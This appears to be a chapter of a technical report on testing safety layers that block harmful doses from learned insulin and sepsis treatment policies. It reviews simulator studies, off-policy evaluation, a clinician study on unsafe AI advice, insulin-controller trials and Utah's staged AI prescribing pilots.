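Zhou and colleagues compared several safety monitors, programs that check each insulin command as a shield does. One used general medical guidelines, such as keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and preventing rapid changes. Another used the twelve rules described earlier, with thresholds learned from faulty runs. The researchers tested both in two simulators, Glucosym and UVA/Padova, each with a different insulin controller.

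| Monitor | Simulator | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | Glucosym | 2% | 32% |
| Medical guidelines | UVA/Padova | 99% | 0% |
| Learned thresholds | Glucosym | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Learned thresholds | UVA/Padova | Under 1% | 2% |

The guideline monitor looked too lenient on one simulator and raised almost constant false alarms on the other. A developer with only one simulator could have drawn either conclusion, depending on which one they used. The controllers also differed, so the simulators may not fully explain the difference in results.

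The learned thresholds did well in both cases, but they had an advantage because the test used the same types of faults as training. They also worked best when fitted to each patient. In three patients the paper describes in detail, thresholds learned from other people's data missed 21–28% of hazards, compared with 2% or less for personal ones.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit of counting. The table counts five-minute steps, but a patient trying to sleep would care about how many nights include a false alarm. The monitor with learned thresholds raised one in 10–12% of the simulated nights that had no hazard.

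Detecting a hazard is also easier than preventing it. When the monitors could correct the insulin dose, the one with learned thresholds prevented 54% of hazards and caused eight new ones through false alarms. A monitor based on a decision tree missed fewer than 1% of hazards, yet it prevented only 40% and caused 227 new ones. The researchers note that the monitors had only an insulin pump to work with, which limited how many hazards they could prevent. Tests of a shield should therefore include the treatment that follows a block.

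### Testing with a policy that is meant to fail

A shield rarely has to intervene when the policy is good, so it should also be tested with a bad policy. Venugopalan and colleagues made their neural network recommend ten times the right amount of insulin and, in a separate test, one-tenth. Their safety layer compares the network's insulin over the past three hours with what a simple controller would have given, and limits the difference. Without this layer, average time in range for 21 virtual patients fell from 88% to 0% with the overdose and to 23% with the underdose. With the layer, it was 78% and 74%.

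This is strong evidence that the layer can contain a badly wrong policy, at least in simulation. But spending 78% of the time in range still means more than five hours a day out of range. After a tenfold overdose, the time below 70 mg/dL matters much more than the average, because low glucose can kill within hours.

The researchers also tested how much the layer interfered with the normal network:

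| Virtual patients | Simple controller | Network alone | Network with safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

The paper describes the loss in time in range as slight, which is fair for adults and children. For adolescents, however, the layer removed almost 90% of the network's advantage over the simple controller, a loss that an average over all patients would hide.

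Another kind of test changes one measurement in an otherwise ordinary case. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes such tests for learned sepsis policies, using changes based on the international guideline. It argues that standard measures show how closely a policy imitates clinicians but cannot detect whether it follows clinical principles. The same method would suit a shield, which should start to block "no treatment" if a tester lowers only the patient's MAP from 70 to 50. The altered patient may be physiologically unrealistic, though, so this works better for finding errors than for estimating how often they occur.

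### What the simulators leave out

The UVA/Padova simulator is the usual choice for diabetes, and its settings determine how hard the test is. In *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) took a controller that had worked well in this simulator under normal conditions and retested it with sensor and pump errors and large unannounced meals. The nine virtual adults spent an average of 19.7% of the time below 70 mg/dL and 10.1% at or below 50 mg/dL, and five of them were at high risk of low glucose. Subtracting insulin on board from each dose raised average time in range only from 79.0% to 81.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

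The simulator version used for this test has ten virtual adults, but Liu and colleagues left one out because that patient's own glucose production stayed suppressed for hours after meals, causing low glucose. A patient unusually prone to low glucose is also the one who most needs a shield's protection, so researchers testing safety should at least report that patient's result separately, even though there may be good reasons to consider the patient unrealistic.

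Zhou and colleagues' runs lasted about 12 hours and included no meals or exercise. The simulator Venugopalan and colleagues used could not vary a patient's insulin sensitivity, so they changed the value that the controller assumed. The simulator also did not include the software that sends commands to the pump. They tested that software by attaching a real pump to a stuffed animal and altering the software to add, drop or change commands. Their checks caught every altered command.

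ICU-Sepsis is much less like a real patient. It represents each patient as one of 716 states and advances in four-hour steps. A separate table gives the average measurements for each state, but individual patients' measurements are not available, so a rule about MAP can be tested only against a group's average. If that average is 62, rule A never applies, even if some patients in the group had a MAP of 50. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice.

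The simulator's invented effects for rare treatments also affect tests of a shield, because shields often block those treatments. Alif and colleagues evaluated two versions of a policy trained with BCQ, an offline method. The original chose a rare treatment at least once in 13% of stays, and the other could choose only common treatments.

| Assumption about rare treatments | Survival without the limit | Survival with the limit | Effect of the limit (percentage points) |
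|---|---|---|---|
| They always kill | 70.50% | 80.34% | +9.8 |
| They match the average common treatment | 80.15% | 80.34% | +0.2 |
| They always cure | 83.82% | 80.34% | −3.5 |

Depending on the assumption, the limit could appear to improve survival greatly, do nothing useful or cause deaths. The middle row shows the simulator's default assumption. Alif and colleagues also prove that, under either of the first two assumptions, restricting a policy to common treatments never lowers the best achievable survival. ICU-Sepsis with its default setting therefore can't show that a frequency limit has blocked a valuable treatment. Alif and colleagues recommend reporting a range of survival for each policy instead of a single figure.

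### Estimating outcomes from hospital records

Researchers usually judge whether a learned policy is ready for patients with *off-policy evaluation*, according to *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026). It estimates from past records how patients would have done under a different policy. A common method is *weighted importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends. For a shielded policy, the weight of stay i and the estimated value are

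$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\varphi}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here π_φ is the probability that the policy and shield together deliver the recorded treatment, π_b is the estimated probability that a clinician would give it, and G_i is the total reward in that stay. The calculation has to use the treatment after blocking, including the fallback, because using the policy's original recommendation would evaluate an unshielded policy that nobody plans to use.

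The weights multiply at every decision, so a few patients can dominate the result. The *effective sample size* measures how badly this happens:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 1,000 patients all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 1,000. If ten of them have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.1, it is about 14.

Most patients can receive zero weight in this kind of comparison. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used weighted importance sampling to compare an AI policy with clinicians on 6,928 patients. If a policy always gave one fixed treatment in each state, and clinicians chose the same treatment 60% of the time, only 0.6⁹, or about 1%, of stays would match on all nine independent decisions. In a group of that size, only about 70 patients would have a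 nonzero weight.

The shield's effect is even harder to estimate. In a stay where the shield never changes a recommendation, the policy behaves the same with and without it, so the stay provides almost no evidence about its effect. If the shield would intervene in 100 stays, the comparison depends on those 100, and within them on the few in which clinicians gave the blocked dose or the fallback. The effective sample size for those stays should be reported separately, because the overall figure may look large enough even when this one is too small.

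A large effective sample size is no protection against confounding either, because it measures only how evenly the weights are spread.

Results from these methods have been inconsistent. Chun (2026), in *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, built a dataset of 54,551 intensive care stays and compared three learned policies. All three gave more vasopressor at lower blood pressures, as a clinician would expect. But estimates of the policies' value varied widely and had overlapping confidence intervals, both with weighted importance sampling and with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a model to predict a policy's value. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in which the apparent performance of learning algorithms changed considerably with the evaluation method and how researchers set up the problem. Random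 treatment sometimes scored better than the learned policies.

A shield that looks beneficial under one estimator could look harmful under another. Off-policy evaluation is useful for spotting a policy that seems clearly bad, but it provides weak evidence that adding a shield saves lives.

### Linking hazards to evidence

A *safety case* brings these tests together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. England's National Health Service requires one for health software. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of the argument about a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers derive requirements for the learned component from the hazards of the whole system, then record evidence that it meets each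 one. A shield written in ordinary code also needs its own requirements and tests.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety case for a learned sepsis policy. Jia and colleagues first mapped how doctors would use the policy. A doctor chooses a dose, sees the policy's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. The researchers used this workflow to identify hazards, and concentrated on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. They turned this hazard into requirements, changed the policy to meet them, and linked the test results back to the hazard.

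Writing out the links makes gaps easier to see. In the 2020 study by some of the same researchers, far fewer patients had a maximum jump in dose under the modified policy than under the original, but still three times as many as under clinicians. That result meets a requirement of "fewer sudden changes" but not one of "no more than under clinicians". Developers who choose the requirement after seeing the results can make almost any policy pass, so they should set a numerical requirement and record its date before testing begins.

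### What a test report should contain

Zhao recommends that healthcare studies report several off-policy estimators, the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. A shield needs more than this. Its test report should contain at least:

- the exact rules, thresholds, measurements and fallback actions, who chose them, and which rules nobody may override
- the software version, the results at every limit and with missing data, and the parts that someone formally verified
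- how reviewers labeled harmful recommendations, whether they knew the shield's decisions, and how often they disagreed
- the number of harmful and harmless recommendations that the shield blocked and allowed, with confidence intervals and the number of separate patients
- the same counts for each hazard and for groups such as children or patients on dialysis
- outcomes for the policy with and without the shield, for a simple baseline, and for a deliberately bad policy with the shield on
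- harm from too little treatment as well as too much, including new hazards caused by false blocks
- the simulator's settings, any patients left out, and the results under different assumptions about rare treatments
- the effective sample size for the stays in which the shield would have changed the treatment
- the effects that only use in a hospital can reveal, such as how many alerts staff receive and whether they change their own decisions in response

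## Evidence from clinicians, trials and staged release

Simulators and old records can't show how a doctor will respond to a harmful recommendation that a shield has let through. Many designs, including the AI Clinician's, depend on that doctor as the last safeguard.

### Doctors given unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 38 intensive care doctors each worked through six sepsis cases on a simulated ward. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In each case, the doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could revise both doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's dose if a machine were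 about to give it automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

| Doctor's response | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
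| Would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Did at least one of these | – | 92% |

The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, which exaggerates the contrast because only the first figure includes requests for a second opinion. The fair comparison is 83% with 29%.

If 83% of the 76 unsafe doses were stopped, about 13 would still have reached a patient. That number falls to six if every senior colleague asked for help would have caught the error. But asking for help had no downside in the simulation, and doctors had already asked in 40% of cases before seeing any AI advice. On a real night shift, the senior doctor may be busy with another patient.

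The doctors also stopped many safe doses. Suppose 2% of a policy's recommendations are unsafe, roughly the rate at which the AI Clinician broke its hazard rules. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the doctors would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so about 94% of the doses they stopped would be safe.

### Rejecting a dose and still moving toward it

Doctors changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's advice. Their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, so there was more room to move. To allow for this, Festor and colleagues calculated

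$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor who plans to give 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.80 and settles on 0.17 has an influence score of 0.1, and may still say that the AI's dose should be stopped. The doctors who moved furthest toward unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would probably limit the harm.

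This complicates the design of the screen that a clinician sees after a block. Showing the blocked dose may help the clinician notice a faulty sensor, but it may also lead them to choose a dose closer to a dangerous one. Showing only the rule and the measurement that triggered it would avoid that risk.

The AI screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the measurements that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted change in the risk of death. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but not significantly more often at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. They may have recognized the unsafe doses from the numbers alone. The study did not compare doctors with and without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

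Each doctor saw two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's decision about stopping the AI's dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it. With so few doctors, the true share who would switch this way could be from under 1% to about 18%.

### The errors a shield leaves behind

The 83% figure comes from extreme doses, which are the ones a shield is most likely to have blocked already. Doctors would need to catch the harmful doses that remain, such as 0.60 micrograms/kg/min of vasopressor for a patient with a MAP of 110, and they may do worse on these. The doctors in the simulation chose widely different initial doses when given identical information about a patient, so a moderately harmful dose could easily look like another doctor's reasonable choice.

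Doctors have an advantage when the shield cannot detect the danger. A doctor who knows that a patient has heart failure may reject a volume of fluid that passes every rule. The 83% is therefore a poor estimate for either kind of error. The conditions were also unusual, since there was no time pressure and a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only one recommendation in a thousand is bad, people may stop looking for bad ones.

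Knowing that a shield has screened the advice could make this worse. Festor and colleagues did not test that effect. They told the doctors that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively, which probably encouraged caution. A message that every dose had passed a safety check might make doctors less cautious.

How much this matters depends on how good the shield is. If it catches a share s of harmful recommendations and the doctor catches a share c of the rest, the share that reaches patients is

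$$(1-s)(1-c)$$

Without a shield, a doctor who catches 83% of unsafe recommendations lets 17% through. A shield that catches 90% would improve on this even if doctors stopped checking completely, because only 10% would get through. With a shield that catches half, doctors would have to catch at least 66% of the remainder to avoid leaving patients worse off than they would be without the shield.

These figures are averages over all hazards. For a hazard that no rule covers, s is zero and any loss of attention by doctors causes harm. If doctors' catch rate for such a hazard fell from 83% to 60%, the share reaching patients would rise from 17% to 40%.

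An experiment could measure the effect by showing two groups of doctors the same recommendations and telling only one group that a safety layer had checked them. Reliably detecting a fall from 83% to 70% would take about 160 unsafe cases per group. If each doctor saw two of these cases, the experiment would need at least 80 doctors per group, or 160 in total, about four times as many as in the simulation.

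Acceptance can be much higher in routine care. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomized trials. In one, hospital doctors treating type 2 diabetes adopted 98.9% of a learned system's insulin recommendations. The advice seems to have been good, since patients' glucose control was about the same as with senior endocrinologists. But doctors who rejected only 1.1% of a worse system's recommendations would not be a strong safeguard. If 2% of its recommendations were harmful, at least 45% of the harmful ones would be accepted.

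### Neural networks that copy a controller

The University of Virginia tested a neural network, the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, that controls an insulin pump without anyone reviewing each dose. The researchers trained it to reproduce the doses that one of their existing controllers gave over about 4.5 million simulated days.

The trial's registry record, *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes 15 adults with type 1 diabetes in a supervised hotel. Each used the network for 18 hours and the original controller for another 18, in random order and with the same meals and activities. Rodrigues and colleagues report that time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.3% with the original controller, and that time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*,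 give 87.5% for the original controller's time in range, but this discrepancy is too small to matter here.

No adverse events occurred, but the network controlled insulin for only 270 hours in total, about 11 days. Fifteen sessions without a serious event are compatible with a true rate of up to about 18% per session. The registry record lists the pump, the glucose sensor and the software platform but gives no dose limits for the network, so the trial is little help in judging a shield.

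The result mainly shows that the network copied the original controller accurately. Given identical inputs, the two controllers' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units/hour. The original's dosing strategy had already been tested, but a policy that finds its own doses through reinforcement learning may choose treatments that nobody has tried. This trial provides little evidence about whether those would be safe.

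A copy is also easier to shield, because the original can run alongside it and take over whenever the two disagree by more than a set amount. But running both all the time would defeat the purpose of the copy, which is to run on a small device. The copy needed 1.4 milliseconds per dose, compared with 8.3 for the original.

AIDANET, a later system from the same university, uses a much smaller network that needs 11 kilobytes of storage. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a pilot trial in which six adults spent a week with AIDANET and a week with their usual care. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with AIDANET (about 23 minutes a day) and 0.9% with usual care (about 13 minutes). With six people, neither difference is reliable, but a shield should prevent extra time below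 70 mg/dL.

According to Rodrigues and colleagues, 99% of AIDANET's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. If the pump makes a decision every five minutes, the other 1% amounts to about three doses a day. A limit on how far a dose can differ from the original algorithm's would cover those and rarely interfere with the rest.

*AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* describes a trial of AIDANET with 34 participants, including 12 adolescents, at three sites. PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists another trial with a target of 40 participants.

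### Learned systems that are not copies

Other trials have tested systems that do more than reproduce an existing controller. They include the hospital trial with the 98.9% adoption rate and a trial of PEPPER, which advises people on mealtime insulin by comparing each meal with similar past cases and adapting the dose.

| System | Comparison | Time in range with the system | Time in range with the comparison |
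|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital insulin advice | Senior endocrinologists | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| PEPPER | Standard dose calculator | 62.5% | 58.4% |

Both differences could be due to chance. The hospital trial lasted only five days, and the PEPPER trial ended early because a device it used went off the market.

PEPPER is the more useful trial for shields because it provides an override rate from real patients. Its safety limits constrained about 5% of recommended doses, far below the 28–34% override rate in the simulated diabetes study. But the trial did not compare PEPPER with and without its limits, so it doesn't show whether the constrained doses were dangerous.

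The same problem affects a trial of two controllers that adjust insulin for exercise. Both used a neural network to predict low glucose and suspend insulin, so the shield itself was learned. Over 76 hours, time below 70 mg/dL was 0.96% with one controller and 1.30% with the other. These are good results for the complete systems, but they don't show how much the network contributed, because both controllers used it.

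Venugopalan and colleagues also report that one person uses GlucOS, which puts a learned dosing model inside a hand-written safety layer, for everyday insulin dosing. In simulation, that layer limited the effects of deliberately bad recommendations. The learned model outperformed the simple controller for this person, but one user's experience can't show how often the safety layer fails. Festor and colleagues cite a 2023 proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning in patients with type 2 diabetes.

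One of the largest benefits in the review came from a voice assistant that adjusted insulin using fixed rules approved by clinicians, not a learned policy. It asked people with type 2 diabetes for their morning glucose and changed their dose accordingly. After eight weeks, 81.3% had reached their glucose target, compared with 25.0% under standard care. The assistant adjusted doses an average of 7.3 times, versus 1.6 times under standard care. Frequent adjustment probably explains much of the benefit, so a trial of a learned policy should compare it with a fixed-rule system that adjusts doses just as often.

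### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has let AI systems prescribe within narrow limits and with physician review that loosens in stages. These limits work like leaving dangerous doses out of an action set, although the systems are not dosing policies like the AI Clinician. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes the first pilot, which the state launched with Doctronic in December 2025. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that a second followed with Legion Health in April 2026. The state added three pilots in October, including Nolla Health's for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

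| Company | What the AI may prescribe | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Start a drug, or renew painkillers, injectables or ADHD drugs |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs for stable patients | Start a drug, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances |
| Nolla Health | New prescriptions from a short list of acne treatments applied to the skin | Prescribe anything outside the list |

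Doctronic's exclusion of injectables rules out insulin injections, and Legion's ban on dose changes rules out the main task of a dosing policy. Nolla's AI has more freedom because it can start a treatment, but a wrong acne cream is usually much less dangerous than a wrong vasopressor dose.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes Nolla's three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Doctronic's pilot is similar. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the first stage as 250 renewals *of each drug class*. That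 would be much stricter, because ten classes would require 2,500 reviews and physicians would have to check the less common drugs too.

### What the first hundred patients can show

If physicians found no errors in Nolla's first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. Both figures hold only if the physicians notice every error. If they caught only 83%, as the doctors did in the sepsis simulation, the upper limit after 100 patients would be about 3.6%.

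A small first stage can also miss a problem that affects only one group. Suppose a treatment on the list is unsuitable during pregnancy and 2% of patients are pregnant. The first 100 patients would include two pregnant patients on average, with a 13% chance of including none. Reviewers would learn almost nothing about how the AI handles pregnancy, even if all 100 prescriptions were correct.

Treating a set number of patients should be required for moving to the next stage, but it should not be enough on its own. The designer should also set the highest acceptable error rate in advance and require enough cases from each group at risk. One serious error might justify returning to full review when ten harmless disagreements about a cream might not.

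The stages also have to suit the treatment. A physician who reviews an acne prescription the next day can still cancel it before it does much harm. Reviewing a norepinephrine dose the next day protects only future patients, because the drug acts within minutes. A policy for vasopressors such as norepinephrine could first run with its output hidden while clinicians treat as usual, then show advice that a doctor must approve, and later make only small changes within a narrow range. Even in the last stage, someone nearby would need to be able to take over.

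### What the state requires

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) contains the legal terms of Nolla's pilot. The pilot lasts 12 months from the date the service opens to customers. The state exempts the company from certain rules but does not endorse the technology, and federal law still applies.

The agreement makes Nolla's own safety protocol binding, and changes to it must be in writing and signed by all parties. For a dosing system, a similar term would stop a company from quietly raising a maximum dose after release. It might not cover an update that changed the learned policy but not the written protocol, even though such an update could make the earlier reviews irrelevant. A stricter agreement would name the software version and require some of the reviews to be repeated after each update.

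Nolla must also have an effective plan to monitor and reduce risks, including those nobody has identified yet. It must keep test systems separate from live ones where applicable, and its terms of service must not limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The liability requirement gives the company a financial reason to look for errors, since it can't use those terms to pass their cost on to patients.

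These terms cover responsibility and process. Regulating a shield for insulin or vasopressors would require more technical detail, including the maximum doses, who may change them, which treatment continues when a sensor fails, and how quickly a person must respond to an alarm.

### Monitoring after release

Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the October pilots could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review. A new problem can go unnoticed for longer when people check fewer decisions. Suppose an update introduces an error into 1% of prescriptions, and physicians check 20 at random each week. They would have about an 18% chance of finding an error in any one week, and would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 150 patients would have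 received a wrong prescription by then.

Finding one error also doesn't show that the system has become worse. If the error rate has always been 0.5%, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of containing at least one error. Reviewers therefore need to compare rates over time, which takes larger samples, or look for errors where they are most likely. For a dosing policy, the second option means checking more cases soon after an update, in patient groups that were rare in the early stages of release, and among patients whose condition worsened even though the shield never intervened.
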